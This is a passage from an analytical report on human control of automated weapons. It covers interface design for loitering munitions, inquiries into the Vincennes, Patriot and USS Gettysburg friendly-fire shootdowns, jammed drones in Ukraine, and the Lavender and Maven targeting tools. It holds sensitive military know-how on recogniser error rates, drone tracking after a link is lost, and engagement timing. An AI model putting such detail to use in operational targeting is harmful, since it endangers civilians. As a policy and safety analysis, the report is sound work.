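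Practice had a clearer effect. In the second of the 2025 experiments on optional detail, students who used the fuller display in their first 50 missions did no better than those who began with the simpler one. The fuller display did help students who used it in their last 50 missions, after 100 others with feedback. They accepted more correct advice and were better at telling it from incorrect advice. People apparently had to learn how to read the charts, including what a missing symbol meant. However, none of these experiments compared trainees who had experienced particular failures with trainees who had only heard about them.

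Boulanin and colleagues take their advice on training from John Hawley, a specialist in human-machine interaction at the US Army Research Laboratory. He wants operators to know how the weapon works and how it will interact with the environment where it is used, and to learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it more closely. They should also be prepared for the risks of using it in battle and have practised with rare and borderline cases. Training must continue throughout their service, because skills fade. This expert advice is consistent with the practice effect, but the report includes no test of a course based on it.

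Trainers can use real failures only if testers have found them. Suppose an army wants to know how a recogniser performs in four kinds of weather, on three kinds of terrain and at three times of day, which makes 36 combinations. To be 95% confident that the error rate in one combination is below 5%, testers need about 59 error-free trials, or more than 2,100 for all 36. If the army tests fewer combinations, its crews should practise with the tested ones and learn which ones are untested. One of the experts whom Puscas interviewed thought the problem was partly cultural, since engineers like to show where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses.

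The results can also stop applying when the software or the surroundings change. Suppose a crew has learned that the recogniser fails in fog, and a software update then fixes this but makes the recogniser worse in snow. Because of its experience, the crew now doubts good detections in fog and trusts bad ones in snow. Moving to another region can mislead the crew in the same way, even if the software stays the same, because different lorries use the roads there.

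Systems that keep learning make these problems worse. Puscas describes how the operator's idea of the machine, the facts on the ground and the machine's own model then all change together. A crew cannot fully rehearse with such a system because the system will learn different things in the field than in training. Even a new screen can cause problems, because operators tend to carry over habits from the old one. An army can hold back updates during a deployment, repeat the tests after each update, and suspend a crew's qualification until the crew has practised with the new version's failures.

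### One screen for a proposed target

One example can combine these findings. On a winter evening, the munition over the country road detects a large, warm vehicle and keeps circling while the operator decides.

The operator first sees live video with no label on the vehicle. The operator must then identify the vehicle and mark every person and other vehicle within the blast radius. The operator enters "armoured carrier, probably" and marks a bus 40 metres behind it.

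The software shows its proposal, also "armoured carrier", only then. The readings behind this proposal are beside the image. The heat and length match the target profile, but trees hide part of the outline. The next line lists refrigerated lorries and buses, the civilian vehicles that the recogniser confused with armoured carriers in tests.

A wider view shows the road, the houses and a bus stop, along with the age of each piece of information. The video is two seconds old, the last reconnaissance of the houses is three hours old, and the traffic survey dates from October.

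The screen compares test conditions with current ones, where a designer might otherwise have put "87%". The tests took place in daylight on dry roads, but it is now dusk and snowing, so the screen reads "no error rate for these conditions". If the tests did apply, the screen would show how many flagged vehicles in this district are expected to be military, 28 in 100, rather than the recogniser's 95% accuracy.

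The operator can answer "civilian", "cannot tell", "people too close" or "look again from another side". The buttons for these answers are as large as the approval button, and none requires a written justification. In this case, the bus is enough reason to refuse. A clock counts down to when the munition must leave, and if the operator hasn't answered by then, the munition leaves without striking.

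| Feature | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| The software's reasons, in simple graphics | Tested on students, who accepted more right advice but on average rejected no more wrong advice |
| Important details always in view | Partly tested; students given the choice often left details closed |
| Operator's judgement first | Gegoff and colleagues tested a related design, with no recommendation at all |
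| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | Untested in these experiments; simpler confidence displays brought students no net gain |
| Wider view of the surroundings | Recommended by Boulanin and colleagues |
| Notice that the machine has no reliable answer | Recommended by an expert whom Puscas interviewed |
| Age of each item | Untested in these experiments; it follows from how quickly a road can change |
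| Several easy ways to refuse, and no strike without an answer | Untested in these experiments; the default follows from the risk of a broken link |

The screen holds much more than the charts that students took 11 to 18 seconds to use, so it suits a munition that can wait a minute or two but is no use to an operator with 15 seconds. Better graphics can't fix this. Removing items would make the screen quicker to read, but Puscas notes that many specialists think a simple display merely hides a system's complexity from its users. The notice about snow should also have appeared before launch, when the commander could still choose another weapon or wait for better weather.

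An army could test the new screen against the old one by planting errors in an exercise. It would need about 270 wrong proposals per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to 83% in the share of errors that crews reject. Without planted errors, if the recogniser were wrong once in 20 proposals, crews would have to review some 5,400 proposals per screen to encounter that many.

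## Investigated accidents with automated air defence

Accident inquiries examine crews who thought they had minutes or seconds to save their own lives, whereas crews in exercises know that nobody is really attacking them. Several of the best-documented accidents involve air defence systems, in which computers track objects in the sky, help to classify them and guide missiles towards them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces have such systems.

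### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and sent the data to operators' consoles, but the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft each one was. Navy investigators recovered the ship's data tapes, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares them with the crew's testimony.

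The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. An aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655 sent a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use, and Aegis never linked any other code to it.

| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude held by Aegis (feet) | In the ship's control room |
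|---|---:|---:|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship reports a fighter to its commander; soon afterwards an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain holds fire, though he has permission to shoot |
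| 06:53:45 | about 15 | over 11,000 | From about now, the captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Five seconds later, the captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought less than a minute of this was real decision time.

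The report of a fighter probably came from a limit of the equipment. The supervisor selected the airliner's symbol as the plane left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the device that queried IFF codes did not follow the selected symbol. It kept querying the same area until someone moved that area by hand, so the supervisor was still querying the area around Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew towards the ship. Radio signals carried unusually far that day, and the investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor saw code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14.

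Nobody has fully explained why the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported that the aircraft was descending when his console would have shown its altitude rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The investigators also thought he might have read out distances that others heard as altitudes. Distances of 11, 10 and 9 miles would have sounded like falling altitudes in thousands of feet.

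Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474 and then adopted 4131, the number used by a nearby American frigate, the Sides. At 06:51 a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute later, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and saw a speed of 448 knots. Two others later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, but it was flying at about 380. The investigators ruled out a crossover of tracks on the data link, but an operator could still have read the wrong aircraft's data under the old number.

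Better displays could have exposed the error. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only in a small readout on each console. The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on his chief adviser on air threats, who had such a readout in front of him but did not check it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain had moved this adviser, his best air-warfare officer, to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer to coordinate the operators. Crist thought this removed a check on the operators' reports.

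The crew trusted one another more than the machine, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Aegis had not identified the aircraft, but it had an altitude and a code from which somebody might have worked out an identification. Kahn and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in saying that the crew rejected a correct identification by the system.

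The crew also misjudged the context. The captain thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Standing orders classed every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. The crew had airline timetables, but the aircraft took off 27 minutes after any scheduled departure. When the pilot did not answer the warnings, the captain took this as a further sign of danger. The pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers and not listening to the distress frequency, where civilian aircraft could have heard the warnings.

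The captain of the Sides, 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless. He considered its height, its path relative to his own ship, the absence of radar emissions and what he knew about F-14s. He reached the right conclusion from similar data, but the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not manoeuvring at 30 knots in a gun battle.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been unidentified and possibly hostile, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Even if Crowe was right, much depended on the context, because his reasons for treating the aircraft as dangerous were that it had taken off from a shared airfield, was approaching the ship and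 did not answer, all of which an ordinary airliner could do.

The inquiry found no negligence and held Iran partly responsible. American officers conducted it without the airliner's flight recorders. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that their tapes contradicted Crowe's first public account, which described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its usual corridor. Three other crew members had supported the coordinator's belief that it was descending, so without the tapes the investigators might well have accepted a dive that never happened. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the tapes showed 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling.

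The investigators recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and working on making the query device follow the selected aircraft. They also recommended that missile exercises include targets that behave like airliners. The defence secretary announced new displays and psychological tests for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The psychological tests address only part of the problem, because even a calm operator could have misread a device that queried one place while showing the symbol of an aircraft in another.

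### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the aircraft's correctly flown approach came to look like an attack.

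As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) heading for the battery. The crew queried its IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. The Cove's *Lessons learned*, from the Australian Army, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which probably includes the interceptor's flight and some time before the crew's decision.

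Patriot's classification rules were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered threats in general but not how to recognise a false alarm.

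The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to query it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider air picture. The board thought the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had that picture.

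Here the crew did not know enough about either the machine or the context. They apparently did not know that the profile for a missile also fitted a descending jet, or that a friendly jet was descending there. Knowing either fact might have made them wait.

### The F/A-18 and an order that meant "fire"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that units tried to provide one by leaving the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but putting the launchers on standby so that it could not fire.

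Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. To prepare to fire, the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, the system could fire immediately, and the only decision left to humans was whether to abort the interceptor in flight. The system fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

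Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley considers this unfair because the board knew what the track had turned out to be, which the officer did not know at the time. Hawley seems right about the order itself, because the Army had created a procedure that used the same words for a precaution and a command to fire.

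The list of eight things a user needs to know does not cover this case, and should also include the machine's current mode. An officer could know Patriot's error rates and the weather that degrades its radar, and still not know how the system would respond to the next order. The American directive on autonomous weapons comes close to this point by requiring interfaces to show the system's status.

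Sharkey treats both shootings as errors caused by having too little time to veto them. This explanation fits the Tornado shooting fairly well, although waiting might have helped mainly by giving the machine time to correct itself. It is less convincing for the F/A-18 because the officer did not realise there was anything to veto until a launcher had fired.

### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions of this war.

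In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and wrongly fired on two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that period, so there was one error for every 20,500 sorties, but errors made up two of the eleven engagements, or 18%. The two rates differ so much because there were few real missiles compared with sorties. A crew that had seen the system perform well against missiles would have had little reason to expect such a large share of errors.

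Some people in the Army had seen the danger much earlier. Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much harder to identify. Early studies, which Hawley worked on, found the automatic mode's rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not handle unusual cases reliably. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

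In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but he says that success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of automation and argued for caution, but it had no effect. After Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when the job consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

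Hawley took part in the dispute he is judging, but the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion and recommended more operator involvement and control. The Army as a whole therefore had the relevant knowledge about the machine for years, in studies and exercise results. The crew in Kuwait had a minute to respond to a missile symbol that they had been trained to believe.

### USS Gettysburg and the cases since

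On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Its crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. One interceptor destroyed a jet equipped to refuel other aircraft, whose crew survived, and another narrowly missed the second jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot at first thought the missile was aimed at a drone.

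The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire, but commanders saw the mistake coming too late to use it.

In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy said the contributing causes were too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. On the Vincennes, an officer did call out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nothing changed.

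The stated causes suggest that the crew mainly lacked knowledge of the context. A crew that has often trained with the carrier's jets should know when to expect them and how they approach. The equipment failures suggest that machine limits mattered too, though this is harder to judge from the Navy's short list of causes. Newer technology had not removed the problem. The Gettysburg's crew made a mistake much like the one in Kuwait 21 years earlier, when a battery mistook a returning aircraft for a missile.

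A similar-looking case from 2026 cannot yet be used as evidence. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a piloted fighter is suspected. If so, the case has little bearing on automated air defence.

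Two airliner shootdowns also come up often in this debate. Investigators have not publicly established what the crew who shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 saw or believed. Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Iran's investigators reported that the missile unit had moved without realigning its equipment, so its operator saw the climbing airliner on a false bearing and took it for an incoming missile.

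### How a small human role came to seem normal

Bode and Watts catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems and studied four systems involved in shootings of civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as designers handed more tasks to machines over time, operators went from actively controlling weapons to passively supervising them. The role left to operators was "minimal but impossibly complex". They had little to do most of the time, and then had to judge a difficult case within seconds.

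They call this kind of control meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate because the task is too fast and complex, and each new step of automation has reduced what people expect human control to include. In their view, decades of using such systems gradually led armed forces to regard a small human role as appropriate, and this unspoken standard could undermine any stricter one that diplomats agree on.

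The Patriot cases support the description of the operator's role. Flight 655 fits less well, because the crew of the Vincennes did a great deal. They labelled the aircraft, argued about it, warned it repeatedly and passed reports to one another. The missile operator asked more than 20 times for permission to direct a guidance beam at the aircraft, while the officer who had to approve kept pressing the wrong buttons. The crew's work was certainly too complex for the conditions, but it was not minimal, and giving them more to do would not have helped.

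The claim about a norm is harder to establish, because a catalogue can show that automation is widespread but not that officers consider the result appropriate. The Defense Science Board considered it inappropriate and asked for more human control. Bode and Watts reply that such criticism changed some procedures without making armed forces reconsider whether to keep adding automation. The UN talks of 2026 give their argument some support, since Singapore cited existing practice in air defence there to oppose a stricter rule.

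They want international law to set three main conditions for the people who use a weapon. Users must have a working understanding of how it selects targets, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation sufficiently; and be able to question what the machine proposes. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado arguably met none of the three main conditions. The officer in the F/A-18 case could have aborted but did not understand enough to know that he should.

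### The missiles that automation stopped

The same war also provides evidence in favour of these systems. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles killed anyone or caused damage to coalition forces. Hawley, despite his criticisms, thinks such engagements are too complex and too fast for people to control step by step. Requiring a person to work through each engagement might have saved three airmen but led to many more deaths on the ground.

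This is a strong argument for automating the interception of ballistic missiles, though the board noted that these were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. The case for letting the same system engage other targets automatically is weaker. Patriot had no general air defence role in that war and was allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles only to protect itself. Commanders could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and required a slower check for everything else.

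That division might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, since the machine had reported a ballistic missile. Armies have also automated the sorting of real missiles from false ones, and an operator can check it only with independent information, such as a second radar or a list of friendly flights. The board wanted better links between systems for this reason, and also asked for safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a battery has to recognise, and they take no extra time from its crew. The British inquiry noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if those who wrote the return procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

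### What inquiries leave unrecorded

An accident inquiry can show what a crew did not know on one occasion, but not how often other crews catch the same error. If Patriot had wrongly classified 100 friendly aircraft during the war and crews had held fire on all but two, that would suggest crews were good at questioning its classifications. If it had wrongly classified only the two aircraft that were shot down, crews would have missed every error. The published inquiries would look much the same in both cases.

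Armed forces rarely investigate a correct decision not to fire. Hawley could offer only anecdotes about the near misses of 1991. Business Insider reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Outsiders learned of that decision because the ship had fired at two others.

Investigators also know the outcome when they judge the evidence. The altitude readout on the Vincennes stands out in the inquiry because investigators now know that it was right and the spoken reports were wrong. In another incident, a crew might trust the display and miss a real attack because the IFF device was querying the wrong place. The inquiries are a good reason to make crews compare independent sources, but investigators cannot tell from them which source will be wrong next time.

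The Vincennes investigators collected one useful comparison, an analysis of the warnings and challenges issued to aircraft in the month before the shooting. Such a record shows how often harmless aircraft fail to reply. If armed forces routinely kept the sensor data and the operator's decision for every alert, including those that ended without a shot, they could tell a crew before its next watch how weak a missing reply is as evidence of hostile intent.

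## What is known of systems now used in war

The Vincennes investigators could check the crew's testimony against the ship's data tapes. Outsiders have no such records for the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They rely on official statements, makers' descriptions, leaks, and investigations by journalists and human rights groups. To judge how much control users have, outsiders would most need to know how long users take over each decision, what they know about the context, whether they know the error rates, whether they can stop an attack, and what pace their commanders demand.

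### Defence against missiles and drones

According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and generally where there are no civilians. Many of these weapons stay in one place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC cites a 2015 working paper for its account of supervised defensive systems, so the description may fit long-established weapons better than the newest ones.

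Human-machine interaction is easiest with air and missile defense systems because few civilian objects move like a ballistic missile, and a crew that stays in one place can learn which aircraft normally fly nearby. Friendly and civilian aircraft are still at risk, as the Patriot and Aegis accidents showed.

The time available to intervene varies widely, though. A ship's crew may have a minute and a half to stop its weapons from engaging a slow missile. A rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away, travelling at 200 metres per second, leaves the vehicle's protection system half a second to respond. Nobody can veto the system's shot in that time. The crew can decide only when to switch the system on, and for that they have to know where their own infantry and any civilians are.

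DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the 2026 war. No public figures show how many of these the defenders engaged automatically or how often an operator held fire. Drones are slower than missiles, but they are easier to confuse with friendly aircraft and may come in groups. A drone that appears 2 km away and flies at 50 metres per second arrives in 40 seconds, so a single operator facing ten at once has 4 seconds for each.

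In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a gun system that detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them automatically. Automatic aiming alone does not make it an autonomous weapon, though JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* gives it as an example of one. A person still decides whether to engage if a marine has to fire each burst, but if the gun also fires by itself, its users have to know beforehand what else flies in the area and where stray bullets would land.

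### Loitering munitions and broken links

The ICRC sees armed forces moving towards more types of target and more offensive uses, citing loitering munitions as an example. A munition that homes in on radar signals, such as Israel's Harpy, has a narrow target profile, but its user still has to know which radars in the area guide airliners. Munitions that recognise vehicles in camera images could mistake many more things for targets. The ICRC also cites a 2021 report by UN experts on Libya, which described a Turkish-made loitering munition, the Kargu-2, as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The experts did not establish that one had chosen and killed anybody in this way.

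In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to fly small attack drones, and the links often fail near the end of the flight. Some drones therefore carry software that follows an object in the camera image. The pilot marks a vehicle while the picture is still clear, and the drone steers itself to that vehicle if the link breaks.

Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has already picked its target. It would become autonomous if it could search for another target after losing the first. An outsider who examined the wreckage might not be able to tell the two apart, since both could use the same camera and processor.

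After the link fails, the pilot cannot act on new information. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from a lorry. Nobody can correct it for the next 25 seconds. In that time, someone could walk about 35 metres, enough to get from a nearby house to the lorry's door, or the driver could get out and surrender.

Distance also makes the original choice harder. If the camera has 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, a six-metre lorry is about 19 pixels long at 100 metres and about 4 at 500 metres. A pilot who expects jamming has a reason to lock on early, when an army lorry is hardest to tell from a civilian one and the drone has furthest to fly without supervision.

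The tracking software can also fail after the link is lost. If the lorry passes behind smoke or trees, the software may start following another vehicle. Designers could make the drone abandon its attack when the image no longer matches well, though this would waste some drones that were still following the correct target. Public evidence does not show which drones in use do this, or how often trackers switch targets.

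*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said people keep the final decision. One developer said that "the direct impact is always carried out by the operator's command". This could describe a pilot who steers the drone until it hits, or one who gives the command when it is still half a kilometre from the target. The companies also have an interest in reassuring buyers.

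Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The pilot can see the target and change the drone's course until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, so it cannot replace radio on every mission. But an army facing heavy jamming can sometimes use it to keep a person in control, instead of having software control the final stage of the attack.

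### When software proposes and a person approves

Lavender, an Israeli tool for finding suspected militants, and Maven, an American targeting platform, are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons by most definitions, because a person formally approves each attack. In an essay for the *Harvard National Security Journal*, the lawyer Marta Bo draws on earlier work by Richard Moyes and a co-author to argue that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons work similarly until force is used. Both propose targets by matching data against a stored profile. She adds that an army could modify some decision-support systems to attack without approval.

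The approval step is then the only difference between this software and an autonomous weapon. It gives a person control only if that person can discover that a proposal is wrong, has enough time to do so, and is really free to refuse it. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion can add little to it. Bo thinks errors may be even more likely in such a process than with an autonomous weapon, because the proposals come so quickly and in such large numbers.

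### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender uses machine learning to score residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Officers reportedly set the score above which the army may treat someone as a target. The Israeli military acknowledges such a tool only in very general terms.

In a February 2023 presentation, the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool starts with people the army already suspects, looks for patterns in their data, and searches the rest of the population for others who fit. A 2021 book that the unit's commander published under a pen name lists possible warning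 signs, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though civilians fleeing a bombardment also change phones and addresses.

This method makes errors hard to measure because people outside the list of known suspects have no confirmed status. To estimate how many civilians the tool flags, somebody has to investigate a sample of the flagged people individually.

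The allegations about how officers used the scores come mainly from the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to a Longreads (2024) summary of his report, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

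Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, also reports that intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found the tool right about 90% of the time. His sources said that superiors pressed for more targets, and that on some days officers lowered the required score because they had run short. If so, the 90% figure would not apply on those days, because a lower threshold includes people who resemble known militants less closely.

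The Guardian reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 people, according to UPI (2024). If 10% of those identifications were wrong, the tool marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The alleged check that a target is male would catch a case where a woman was using a suspect's phone, but it would miss every man the software had wrongly marked, a flaw at least as troubling as the check's length.

Lack of staff does not fully explain such a short check. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At an hour each, they would take 100 officers a little over nine 40-hour weeks. That delay would be serious in a war, but an army could assign that many people. If the allegation is true, commanders could have had the cases reviewed much more thoroughly by accepting a slower start.

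The Israeli military denies the central claims. In its published response to The Guardian, it said that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the tool "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

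These accounts may conflict partly because the IDF describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what they and their colleagues did. An army can require independent checks that some of its units ignore. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Its denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, unless the military means that an analyst, not the software, makes the final identification. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

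Israeli officers showed journalists a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone locations to estimate how many residents had left each one. They said this informed what actions and weapons the army could use there. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system in the source code of an Israeli military website, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

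Software that estimates population from active phones can make a full district look empty. Suppose 400 phones are active in a block before the war and power cuts leave half of them without charge. The software would show that half the residents had left, even if everyone had stayed. Israel had cut its power lines to Gaza, and the war had badly damaged the phone network, so an officer had to know about both problems to interpret the software's map. Whether officers knew is not public.

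### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user can validate the label, compare the aircraft or missiles that the software ranks for the strike, order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

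Officials have confirmed that the United States relied heavily on Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that American forces used it to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense. Senior officials also said that it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Cooper said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he did not name any system.

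None of this shows how long a person spent on each target. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once and planners may have prepared targets months earlier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an exercise in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Working throughout that first day, 20 people would have had a combined 29 minutes or so for each target, compared with 48 hours for 2,000 people.

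Palantir's own claims imply a much shorter time per target. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said that a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026 (quoted in Rudaw). Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about 10 minutes per target.

Supporters say that the software saves time on collecting information, not on judgement. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Sankar's fifty analysts, if they worked 40-hour weeks for six months, would have spent about 52 hours on each of a thousand targets, and 3% of that is roughly an hour and a half. If the software had eliminated only the gathering, that hour and a half of analysis would remain, not 10 minutes. Both men were speaking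 loosely and have reason to praise the system, but their figures together suggest that it has also reduced the time spent on judgement.

Speed can also protect people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites a general who said that artificial intelligence cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The article, by an American air force officer, still concludes that analysts need to know when to question the machine.

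They would need Maven's error rates for that. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Maven's models have probably improved since then. The figures don't show how often Maven labelled civilian objects as military, which matters most to people on the ground. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

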